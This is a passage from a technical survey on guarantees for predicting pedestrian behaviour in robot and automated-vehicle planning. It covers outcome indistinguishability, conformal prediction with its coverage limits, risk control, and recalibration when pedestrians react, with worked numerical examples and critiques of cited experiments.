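The examples so far assume that each person at the kerb has a probability of crossing, such as 0.1 or 0.5. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid asks whether an individual has a true probability at all. He considers the death rate among people who share certain facts with a man called Sam, and sees little evidence that this rate would settle at some value as we add more facts about him.

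Dawid makes more progress by starting with the forecasts. If two forecasters use the same information, and each is calibrated on every subset of cases that anyone could select using that information, their forecasts must become equal in the long run. The probabilities are therefore almost unique, but only relative to the information used, and changing the forecasts for any finite number of people does not affect the result. No forecasting method can guarantee such calibration for every possible sequence of events. Dawid argues against judging the forecasts by how close they come to objective individual risks, because he thinks "there are no such things".

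Outcome indistinguishability compares recorded outcomes with simulated ones and never uses an individual's true probability, so it can be applied without settling whether behaviour is random or fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow for every outcome being fixed. Suppose that 30% of pedestrians always cross and the rest never do, but no test in the family can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone passes, just as it would if each pedestrian had a 30% chance of crossing.

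As Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, a predictor can therefore pass even though it is an incorrect model of the world. A test that received two decisions by the same person could distinguish the two cases, but the basic definition gives each test only one outcome. New information can also expose an incorrect model. If a camera began to record where people were looking, tests that used their gaze might identify those who always cross, and the predictor would fail. The correction procedure could then continue from the existing predictor.

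### What finite data can prove

If we fix a finite family of tests in advance and have independent cases that the predictor hasn't been trained on, we can estimate every gap between real and simulated outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,500 cases are enough to estimate the gaps for 1,000 tests to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate. A million tests require about 14,000 cases. If the largest measured gap is 0.01, we can conclude with the same confidence, and without a model of how people decide, that the predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability with ε = 0.06 for the population from which the cases came.

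Building a predictor that will pass takes more data than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed for an average error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four, though four times is enough for a small, fixed number of groups. Forecasting several quantities at once may take even more data, since the bound in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) grows as 1/ε^(k+2) for k quantities. A two-dimensional Gaussian has five quantities, two for the centre and three for the covariance, so the exponent would be seven if the theorem's conditions hold for them.

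When nobody knows which tests to choose, a program can learn one from the data. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, simulate an outcome for each held-out case and train a second classifier, the distinguisher, to separate real outcomes from simulated ones. They then use it to score cases it wasn't trained on and count how often a simulated case scores higher than a real one. A share of 50% means the distinguisher does no better than chance. For the constant forecast at our kerb, the best possible distinguisher would reach 62%.

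A share clearly above the chosen tolerance is evidence against the predictor, but a share near 50% is weaker evidence in its favour, because a better distinguisher might have found a difference. The statistical guarantee is exact only in the limit of many cases, and it requires the distinguisher's training to be stable.

None of these methods gives a guarantee about the forecast for an individual person. The same limit applies in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), which predicts whether a camera-controlled vehicle will stay safe. Its bound on calibration error applies to the average over a bin of forecasts, not to each forecast in the bin.

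The choice of groups or tests also determines which mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose that children make up 1% of the people at a kerb and ε is 0.05. A test that outputs 1 only for children can't produce a gap larger than 0.01, so the predictor could output 0 for every child and pass, even if every child ran into the road. Multicalibration would detect this if "children" were one of the groups, because it compares forecasts and outcomes within each group. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee requires groups to be above a minimum size, and lowering that minimum from 10% to 1% of the population makes their bound on the data needed about 32 times as large.

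## A robot planner with conformal bounds on pedestrian prediction error

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues improved the training of predictors that estimate their own uncertainty, but the predictors' outer ellipses were still too small. Conformal prediction instead sets the size of a prediction set from the predictor's errors on recorded data. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) presents a robot planner that uses this method. The planner draws a disc around each predicted pedestrian position and chooses a path that stays clear of the discs.

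The method works with any predictor, since a poor one gets larger discs, and it needs no model of how people walk. But it assumes that the recorded scenes and the new one come from the same distribution, and that pedestrians don't react to the robot.

### The rank of a new error

Suppose we have trained a predictor and set aside K other recorded scenes for calibration. In each scene, we measure the distance between each pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, say one second ahead, and keep the largest. This gives K errors, and a new scene will add one more.

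Under exchangeability, we could reorder these K + 1 errors without changing their joint probability. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1, and the probability that it is among the p smallest is p/(K + 1). (Ties can only raise this probability.) To cover the new error with probability at least 1 − δ, we choose

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the pth smallest past error as the radius of the disc.

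With 19 past errors and δ = 5%, p is 19, so the radius is the largest past error. The new error exceeds it only if it is the largest of all 20, which has a probability of 1/20. With 18 past errors, p is still 19, but there is no nineteenth error, so the radius has to be infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that a finite radius requires at least (1 − δ)/δ past errors.

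Only whole scenes have to be exchangeable, not the moments within a scene. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) says this explicitly and allows positions at different times to be correlated, as they always are when someone walks. But 20 errors from one person's walk can't replace errors from 20 scenes.

### Dividing the failure probability over time

A robot has to avoid pedestrians throughout its run. The probability that at least one of several discs fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities (Boole's inequality). For a run of T steps, Lindemann and colleagues therefore allow each step a failure probability of δ/T.

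Splitting a total of 5% evenly over 20 steps gives each step 0.25%. A finite disc then requires at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration scenes. With exactly 399 scenes, the radius is the largest past error, and with 2,000 it is the fifth largest.

The sum is a worst case, in which no scene has more than one failure. The total would be 4.9% if failures at the 20 steps were independent, and 0.25% if they always occurred in the same scenes. Some clustering is likely, because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is probably still far from the forecast at the next step.

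Later methods avoid the division by giving each scene a single score. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) normalises the error at each step by its typical size, which must come from separate data, and takes the largest result over the trajectory. One application of the rank formula then covers all steps, so 19 calibration scenes are enough for a finite bound at 5%. With 2,000 scenes, the bound depends on the hundredth-largest score. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a similar score with optimised weights.

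### From discs to distances

Let r be the distance that the robot must keep, C the radius of the disc, ŷ the predicted position of a pedestrian and y the actual one. The planner looks for the cheapest path on which every planned robot position x is at least r + C from ŷ. If the pedestrian is inside the disc, then

‖x − y‖ ≥ ‖x − ŷ‖ − ‖ŷ − y‖ ≥ (r + C) − C = r

so the robot keeps its distance. It carries out only the first movement of the plan, observes the pedestrians again and makes a new plan. For this reason, the safety proof uses only the discs for one step ahead. The discs for later steps influence which route the planner chooses and whether it finds one.

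Suppose the predictor forecasts that the pedestrian at the kerb will wait, but 30% of people cross. To reach 95% coverage, the disc for 4.8 seconds ahead needs a radius of about 6.2 metres, while 0.65 metres is enough for half a second ahead. A car that replans every half-second can base its guarantee on the small disc, but the large one may still block its route.

The theorem assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step, so it guarantees nothing if the discs block every route. This assumption also weakens the guarantee for runs in which the planner succeeds. Suppose the planner finds valid plans throughout in only half of all scenes. The discs fail in at most 5% of all scenes, but if those failures all occur in the half with valid plans, the robot may come too close to pedestrians in 10% of that half.

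The guarantee also applies only at the time steps. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres in half a second. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends prediction sets to the times between steps, if we know a limit on how fast the trajectory can change.

### Two simulated tests

In the first test, a program called ORCA simulated three pedestrians avoiding one another. Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 scenes for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Their predictor was a social LSTM, a neural network that shares information between neighbouring pedestrians. The robot's run lasted 20 steps of an eighth of a second, with a permitted failure probability of 5%. In 498 of the 500 test scenes (99.6%), the discs drawn at the start contained every pedestrian at all 20 steps. This is well above the required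 95%, as we would expect if failures cluster. Replanning at every step reduced the average value of the cost function, which was based on the robot's speed, from 414 to 367.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drove through an intersection with four pedestrians, who had random starting points, destinations and speeds. The test used 1,000 scenes for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the car replanned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. In one of the 100 runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than allowed. The one-step discs contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

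This planner differed from the one in the theorem in three ways. First, the researchers divided the 5% by 30 because they had limited calibration data, although a 30-second run has 60 steps. Boole's inequality therefore guarantees only that the total failure probability is at most 10%. Dividing by 60 would still have given finite discs, each with the largest recorded error as its radius. Second, for each forecast length, they used the smallest radius from any time in the run. Third, they let the planner break the distance rule with a penalty, because its model of the car didn't match CARLA's.

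The theorem limits the probability of a violation. The researchers describe it as meaning at most five violations in 100 runs, and say the result confirms it. However, if each run failed independently with a probability of exactly 5%, more than five of 100 would fail about 38% of the time. One violation in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%. In both tests, the same simulator produced the calibration and test scenes, so exchangeability held by design. The tests therefore provide no evidence about whether it holds for real pedestrians.

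### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee averages over the calibration scenes as well as the new one. If many manufacturers each recorded their own 2,000 scenes, computed discs and sent out a robot once, at least 95% of the robots would keep their distance throughout. A single manufacturer who uses the same discs for thousands of runs may have a success rate above or below 95%.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* describes how much a disc's actual failure rate can differ from the permitted rate. Once the calibration errors are known, the disc's coverage is fixed. Across calibration sets, coverage follows a beta distribution if errors vary continuously. With 2,000 scenes in each calibration set and a permitted failure rate of 0.25% per step, the actual rate exceeds 0.25% for 44% of sets and lies between 0.08% and 0.51% for 95% of them. With the minimum of 399 scenes,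 one set in 40 produces a disc that fails more than 0.92% of the time.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the problem on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90% coverage on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. But it failed a stricter test, which required at least 90% of the calibration sets to give at least 90% coverage. Coverage varies between calibration sets following a beta distribution, under which only about half of the sets are expected to reach 90%.

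Larger discs can give a guarantee for the particular calibration set. If we set the radius of the disc for one step to the largest of 1,197 past errors, we can be 95% confident that the disc fails at most 0.25% of the time, because 0.9975¹¹⁹⁷ is just under 5%. With 2,394 scenes, we can be equally confident about all 20 steps together.

### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

The guarantee also averages over situations, which makes it a guarantee of marginal coverage. If the discs contain the pedestrian in 95% of cases for nine people in ten and in 45% for everyone else, marginal coverage is

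0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

The discs meet a specification of 90% marginal coverage, even though they fail most of the time for one person in ten. Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage in each situation.

A planner can make this problem worse by using different predictors for different pedestrians. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) save computing time by using an accurate predictor only for pedestrians likely to come near the robot. They calibrate each predictor's discs on all recorded trajectories, but marginal coverage over all pedestrians doesn't guarantee the same coverage among those selected as dangerous, who matter most.

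Coverage can also vary greatly within a single run. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, simulated a robot whose path was crossed by fast pedestrians unlike those in its training. The discs had a target coverage of 90%, and the robot adjusted their size during the run. For predictions one step ahead, they covered 88% of positions at time step 10, 52% at step 40 and 91% at step 80. Ellipses that stretch in the direction of recent errors raised coverage at step 40 to 74% and average coverage from 77% to 81%, still below the target. Across the tests, the ellipses' average area was 60% smaller than the discs'. The robot also capped the size of both shapes, which removes the formal guarantee.

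### Why exact conditional coverage is uninformative

Requiring 95% coverage in every situation, whatever the distribution of the data, would be better but impractical. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, which shows that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length in almost every situation that includes continuous measurements, such as distance and speed, as situations usually do. The data contain no other case exactly like such a situation, so without further assumptions, people in it might behave quite differently from people in nearly identical ones.

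Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement. Suppose that coverage must be at least 95% in every group of situations that makes up at least 10% of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% marginal coverage. Even if all the failures fell into one group containing 10% of cases, its failure rate would be 0.5%/10% = 5%. The paper's main theorem proves that no method valid for every distribution can produce substantially shorter intervals on average.

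This is because data without repeated situations can't show whether behaviour is random or determined by the exact details of each situation. If the details determine the outcome, the situations in which a method fails form a group, and the guarantee has to hold for that group too. For the planner with 20 steps, the crude method would reduce the permitted failure rate per step from 0.25% to 0.025%, which would raise the minimum number of calibration scenes from 399 to 3,999.

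Better guarantees are possible if someone chooses groups of situations in advance. The simplest way is to use fixed groups, such as "standing at the kerb" and "already walking", and calibrate each one separately. Each group then needs its own 399 scenes. The groups must also depend only on what the robot can observe beforehand, so "people who are about to turn round" can't be one of them.

The groups may overlap. One could be all situations within a certain distance of a given one. Barber and colleagues compute a radius for every sufficiently common group and give each person the largest radius among the groups that include them. The resulting prediction sets are close to the best possible of their type if the family of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. If the family can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 situations, where n is the number of data points, the crude method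 is again essentially the best.

Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026), in *eCP*, note that prediction sets, such as these discs, can become so large over long periods that the guarantee is uninformative. To shrink them, they assume symmetry, for example that rotating a scene should rotate the forecast with it, and average the predictor's outputs over such transformations. They prove that this makes the sets smaller on average and propose an experiment on pedestrians.

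### Adjusting the discs during the run

Exchangeability fails if the crowd changes after calibration. *When Environments Shift* (2026) keeps the form of the 2022 planner but uses prediction sets designed to remain valid in a changed environment. Its theorem still assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step.

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) adjust the discs during the run, enlarging them after a failure and shrinking them after a success. They prove that over T steps, the share of one-step failures is at most δ plus an allowance that shrinks towards zero as T grows. This bound holds without exchangeability, but it limits the long-run frequency of failures, not the probability of failure at the next step. For example, a rule that used infinite discs for nine of every ten steps and discs of radius zero on the tenth would meet a 10% target. The allowance also shrinks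 slowly, at a rate that depends on a tuning constant. If that constant is 1, the allowance is still 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

Guo and colleagues don't assume that a safe plan always exists. Their planner penalizes entering the discs instead of forbidding it. It then checks the plan against the discs and, if the plan fails, tries alternatives such as slowing down, turning or braking. The final theorem gives an upper bound on how often the robot comes too close to someone. This bound includes the share of steps at which no action passed the check or the robot lost track of a pedestrian.

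The researchers tested the planner in a simulated area 10 metres square with up to 12 pedestrians. In one comparison with eight pedestrians, a planner that treated adaptive discs as forbidden areas reached its goal in 20% of runs and took 59 seconds on average. The new planner always reached the goal and took 29 seconds on average, but its collision rate was 20%, compared with 10% for the other planner. The researchers also ran the system on a four-legged robot.

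### Bounding the error in a safety value

A disc treats all errors of the same size alike, whether the pedestrian is closer to the robot than predicted or further away. Conformal risk control allows a more relevant measure of error. Suppose that a setting λ determines how cautious a system is, and that its loss in each case is between 0 and B and never rises as λ increases. With n calibration cases, we choose the smallest λ for which

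(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss in the new case. Under exchangeability, the expected loss in that case is then at most α. If λ is the radius of a disc and the loss is 1 when the disc fails to contain the pedestrian and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on how we define the loss. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to software agents that operate mobile phones, with a loss of 1 whenever the agent carries out a harmful action. At α = 1%, at most 1% of proposed actions are both harmful and carried out. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out may be harmful.

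In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a safety value. They define h as the squared distance between robot and person minus the square of a safe distance, which is 1 metre in their first experiment. The safety value is the rate of change of h plus h, minus a small correction for the time between decisions. If this value stays at or above zero, the robot may approach the person, but it must slow its approach as h shrinks.

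The robot can compute only a predicted safety value, because the true one depends on what the person does. The loss is the amount by which the difference between the two exceeds a margin λ. Risk control limits the expected loss to α + β, where β is included because successive moments of an interaction aren't exchangeable. By Markov's inequality, the loss is greater than (α + β)/γ with probability at most γ. If the predicted safety value is at least λ + (α + β)/γ, the robot is therefore safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − γ.

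The required margin can be large. With α = 0.01, β = 0 and a failure probability γ of 1%, the term (α + β)/γ equals 1. If neither the robot nor the person is moving, the required distance rises from 1 metre to at least 1.41 metres. A β of 0.01 would double this term, and Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that β is difficult to compute. The loss also counts errors in both directions, although the proof requires a bound only on cases where the true value is lower than predicted.

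The experiments compared a planner that ignores uncertainty about people with two versions of the new method. One version uses a fixed λ, and the other uses a neural network to choose λ for each situation. The first experiment was a head-on meeting with one person, repeated 100 times. The second used five crowd scenarios, each run 100 times.

| Planner | One person: collisions / violations / goal reached | Crowd: collisions / violations / goal reached |
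|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 16% / 57% / 100% | 38.8% / 81.4% / 96.4% |
| Fixed λ | 0% / 1% / 14% | 10.2% / 49.0% / 31.6% |
| Adaptive λ | 2% / 15% / 78% | 3.0% / 53.2% / 84.8% |

A violation means the robot broke the safety constraint, not necessarily that it hit anyone. The adaptive version greatly reduced collisions and still reached its goal in most runs. But Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't quite meet their 99% safety target, because the neural network's estimates of λ are imperfect. They also state settings of α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, but γ in the theorem is the permitted probability of failure, so this value would guarantee safety with a probability of only 1%.

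Even a true 99% guarantee would apply to only one time step. The head-on meeting lasted 80 steps, and if failures were independent, the robot would stay safe for the whole meeting in only 45% of runs (0.99⁸⁰). Dividing a total failure probability of 5% over the 80 steps, as the 2022 planner does, would allow 0.0625% per step. With α unchanged and β = 0, the extra term would then be 16, and the robot would have to stay at least 4.1 metres from a person standing still.

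The calibration data came from simulated people. For the crowd scenarios, the researchers trained the model of human behaviour on recordings of real pedestrians, but those recordings included no robots.

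## A car and a pedestrian who react to each other

Lindemann and colleagues' planner learns from recorded scenes, on the assumption that pedestrians would walk the same way whatever the robot did. Real pedestrians adjust to vehicles. In an experiment described in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), automated cars that yielded while showing a moving pedestrian symbol were 9.7 metres away, on average, when people started to cross, compared with 6.2 to 7.1 metres for the other yielding cars.

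*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction to settings where people react. Its guarantee depends on a limit on how strongly they react.

### The circle

Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a car that keeps well away from them. The pedestrians hardly react, so the predictor's errors are small and conformal prediction gives a small safety radius. The planner then lets the car drive closer. Pedestrians now stop or step aside, and their paths leave the predicted area. The engineers can collect new data and compute a larger radius, but the car then keeps further away, so the new data also describe how people react to a car that drives differently from the current one.

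Exchangeability fails at every such update because the car's own plan changes the distribution that the paths come from. The planner in *When Environments Shift* deals instead with changes in traffic density, visibility or social norms, which can happen whatever the car does.

### Recalibrate, then add a margin

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues divide the work into episodes. In each episode, the car carries out one fixed plan many times, and the pedestrian's intentions vary from run to run. The error of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at the same moment. A tube of radius r around the predicted path contains every path whose error is at most r.

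1. Choose a starting radius that is known to be safe, and find the best plan that stays clear of the tube.
2. Carry out the plan repeatedly and compute q, the radius that these runs show to be sufficient for the current plan.
3. Calculate how far the switch to the next plan could move the pedestrian.
4. Add that distance to q to get the next radius, find a new plan and repeat.

Step 3 uses two constants. The first, β, limits the pedestrian's reaction. If no control input of the car changes by more than d, no position of the pedestrian changes by more than βd. The second limits how much the planner changes the controls when the radius changes. Their product, κ, is the furthest the pedestrian can move for each metre of change in the radius. The next radius r′ must therefore satisfy

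r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

When q is no larger than the current radius r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.3, this gives a radius of 1.4/1.3, or about 1.08 metres. The radius falls by 0.92 metres, so the pedestrian's path may shift by 0.28 metres, and adding that shift to q gives the new radius of 1.08 metres. If q stays at 0.8 metres, the radius falls to 0.86 metres in the next episode and 0.81 metres in the one after.

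When q is larger than r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which is 1.09 metres for r = 0.8 and q = 1. The radius exceeds q because even switching to a more cautious plan may change what the pedestrian does.

The calculation of q allows for the limited number of runs. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, q is the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. With 95% confidence, the next tube contains the pedestrian's whole path in at least 90% of runs. If the planner finds a plan that avoids this tube, the car keeps its distance in at least 90% of runs too. The remaining 5% risk of a misleading sample applies to each episode separately. Keeping the total risk to 5% over 20 episodes would require using the 955th smallest error, a modest increase from the 939th.

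The pedestrian reacts during a run, but the car changes its plan only between episodes. If someone steps out unexpectedly, nothing in this method makes the car brake. Lindemann and colleagues' planner, by contrast, replans at every step.

### The simulated pedestrian

The first test simulated five seconds of movement in 50 steps. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 metres per second, and the car's presence added a velocity directly away from the car, of 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre and 0.2 at 2 metres. The predictor left out this effect by design. The car had to stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian.

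With the new method, the radius shrank and settled at about 0.78 metres, while the tube's coverage and the share of safe runs stayed at the 90% target. Two methods that calibrated only once used radii of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage fell to near zero. A third recalibrated in every episode but left out the margin for the pedestrian's reaction. It started with a very large radius, so its first data showed how the pedestrian moved when the car passed at a distance. Its coverage was near zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius stabilised.

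Coverage near zero removes the proof of safety, but it doesn't measure how often the car broke the distance rule. With a radius of 0.54 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.34 metres from the predicted position. If the car is at that minimum distance and the pedestrian is 0.78 metres from the predicted position, the two could be anywhere from 0.56 to 2.12 metres apart, depending on the direction of the error. In this simulation the pedestrian reacts by moving away from the car, so many of the errors may have been harmless.

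Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated three vehicles that reacted to one another. One-time calibration missed 40.4% of positions, although the limit was 10%. Yet vehicles collided in only 2.33% of runs, compared with 35% when the planners made no allowance for prediction errors. With two vehicles, one-time calibration erred in the opposite direction, missing 0.3% of positions when 15% were allowed. There were no collisions, but the vehicle using it failed to reach its goal in 9.5% of runs, some of them because of deadlocks.

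Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly. Their new radius is a weighted average of the old radius and a new measurement, with a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on the measurement. The shrinking rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is also a weighted average, with a weight of 1/(1 + κ) on q, or 0.77 for κ = 0.3. Binny and Dixit tune the weight, whereas the newer method derives it from the limit on people's reactions. Binny and Dixit's safety guarantee also applies only to the final plan, once the radii have stopped changing. In the three-vehicle test, the radii started changing again when the procedure ran past its stopping point, unless it also retrained the predictor.

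### Quadcopters and the convergence condition

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others. The prediction radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 after one episode and to about 1.02 after five. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Calibrating only once kept the radius at 1.31 metres and gave a lower score.

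All the methods, including one-time calibration, avoided collisions in every run. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so a change of plan had little effect on their behaviour. The test therefore shows an improvement in efficiency but not in safety.

The group's radius was the largest of five radii, each calculated for one quadcopter. This guarantees 90% coverage for each quadcopter separately, but only 50% for all five together, because their failure rates could add up. The allowance for having only 200 runs made each radius the 198th smallest error, which helps explain why the measured coverage was higher than 50%.

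The test used κ = 0.6, but the theorem that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3. In the theorem, apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is 0.86 for κ = 0.3 but 3 for κ = 0.6, so for κ = 0.6 the bound grows with each episode. The radius converged anyway, probably because the formula describes the worst case, in which the radius has to expand. For episodes in which the radius shrinks, the proof gives a factor of 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6. The safety guarantee doesn't require κ to be below 1/3, but κ must be a true limit on the reaction, and the formulas for the next radius require it to be below 1.

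### Small changes that tip a decision

The limit β can be very loose even for a pedestrian who reacts smoothly, because the formula compounds small effects at every step. For the simulated pedestrian, it gives about 190 metres for a change of 1 metre per second in the car's velocity, even if the two always stay 0.8 metres apart. The push never exceeds 1 metre per second, so the pedestrian's positions under two different plans can't differ by more than 10 metres within five seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be overly conservative. They suggest trying a range of plans and using the steepest change in the pedestrian's path between any two of them.

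The problem is harder when the pedestrian is still deciding whether to step out. Suppose a pedestrian crosses only if the car is at least four seconds away, and the car is 40 metres away. At 9.9 metres per second, the car is 4.04 seconds away and the pedestrian crosses. At 10.1 metres per second, it is 3.96 seconds away and the pedestrian waits. After 4.8 seconds, the pedestrian's positions in the two cases are 6.2 metres apart, so β must be at least 31 metres for each metre per second of difference in speed. If we compare speeds of 9.99 and 10.01 instead, β must be at least 310. No finite β is large enough for every pair of speeds, and an estimate from trial plans would depend on how close together the plans were.

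Several studies describe crossing as this kind of choice. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) reports that people facing a yielding car cross either well before the car slows down or only once crossing is clearly safe, and that one threshold cleanly separates the two groups in its data. *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) models decisions at Chinese zebra crossings with a threshold on how hard the car would have to brake. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) assumes that people accept or reject a gap at its start and then keep to their decision. This assumption doesn't cover pedestrians who turn back halfway, though turning back is also an abrupt change.

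A limit on reactions is more plausible for a population than for each person. Suppose that people's thresholds are spread evenly between 2.8 and 6.8 seconds, so that 30% cross when the car is four seconds away. Slowing the car from 10.1 to 9.9 metres per second then changes the decision of only 2% of people. Binny and Dixit make their assumption about the distribution of paths and measure its change by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that paths would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is at most 0.02 × 6.2 metres, or about 0.12 metres.

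But the safety radius can still jump. Suppose that at another kerb only about one person in ten crosses, and the predictor forecasts that everyone will wait. Those who do wait stay within half a metre of the forecast. If the share who cross rises from 9% to 11%, the radius needed for 90% coverage rises from at most 0.5 metres to about 6 metres. Binny and Dixit also assume that the radius changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance. They argue that this multiple is at most 1 under mild conditions, but in this example it would have to be over 40.

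For decisions like this, limiting the share of people who change their minds would make more sense. If a new plan changes the behaviour of at most 2% of people, a radius that covers 92% under the old plan covers at least 90% under the new one. Binny and Dixit mention a suitable measure, the total variation distance, as an alternative to theirs. The engineers would still need a margin for people who only adjust their paths slightly, and would have to check the 2% figure against how real pedestrians behave.

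At our kerb, 30% of people cross, so a 90% tube around a forecast of waiting already includes crossings. A few more crossings would hardly change its radius, and the guarantee would still hold if the car could find a plan that avoids the tube. The starting radius would have to be at least as large, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that someone knows a safe starting radius.

Neither of their tests included people. The simulated pedestrian never decides whether to cross, so the car test doesn't challenge the assumption of a limited reaction. Laboratory experiments often leave out one side's reactions too. In the virtual-reality study by Wang and colleagues, for example, the car didn't respond to the participant. The pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* would allow a harder simulated test, because it chooses between stopping, walking, running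 and stepping back every 0.3 seconds as the traffic changes.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Adjusting the prediction sets during the run, as the planner in *CoCoNav* does, requires no limit on people's reactions. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for this. Let α be the permitted share of misses and αₜ the setting used at step t. A lower setting gives a larger prediction set. After each step, the method updates the setting:

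αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If the setting falls below zero, the prediction set becomes infinite and the next outcome can't be a miss. The number of misses in T steps can therefore exceed αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21 if the setting starts at 0.1.

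This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including the movements of people who react to the car. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses it for that reason, and gives the example of a pedestrian who stops when a robot comes too close. The paper's theorem puts a lower limit on the probability of safety averaged over time, provided the planner always finds a valid plan. In simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, with a permitted failure rate of 5%, the planner met this condition in 80.9% of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those.

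A guarantee about an average over time gives a particular pedestrian little protection. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share prices and judged it by coverage over 500 trading days, so later successes could offset a bad week. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as an average over an infinitely long run, so no finite number of violations can breach the specification. Its worked example permits a 5% share of misses and uses a step size of 0.0008. If the setting starts at 5%, the formula allows 63 misses beyond the permitted share. A robot could therefore take 50 steps to pass someone, miss at every step and still be within the bound.

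The method would usually do better than that, because Sheng and colleagues base the radius on the last 30 errors, so a large error enlarges it at the next step. But the radius grows only after the pedestrian has done something unexpected. Their tests used recorded paths of real pedestrians, who could not react to the robot.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. It turns these into bounds on coverage by assuming that coverage changes smoothly with the setting, which is doubtful if people either cross or wait.

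Controlling the average more tightly doesn't solve the problem either. Even if every prediction set had exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the number of misses in 10,000 independent steps would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the total closer to 1,000 than that, a method has to make the sets too large after more misses than expected and too small after fewer. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that these errors in size are unavoidable when the permitted deviation of the average shrinks faster than 1/√T. The result applies to the update rule with a fixed step size, whose permitted deviation shrinks as 1/T. A car using this rule would therefore tend to leave too little room for the next pedestrian after a long run of accurate predictions.

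## Driving rules that assume limits on human behaviour

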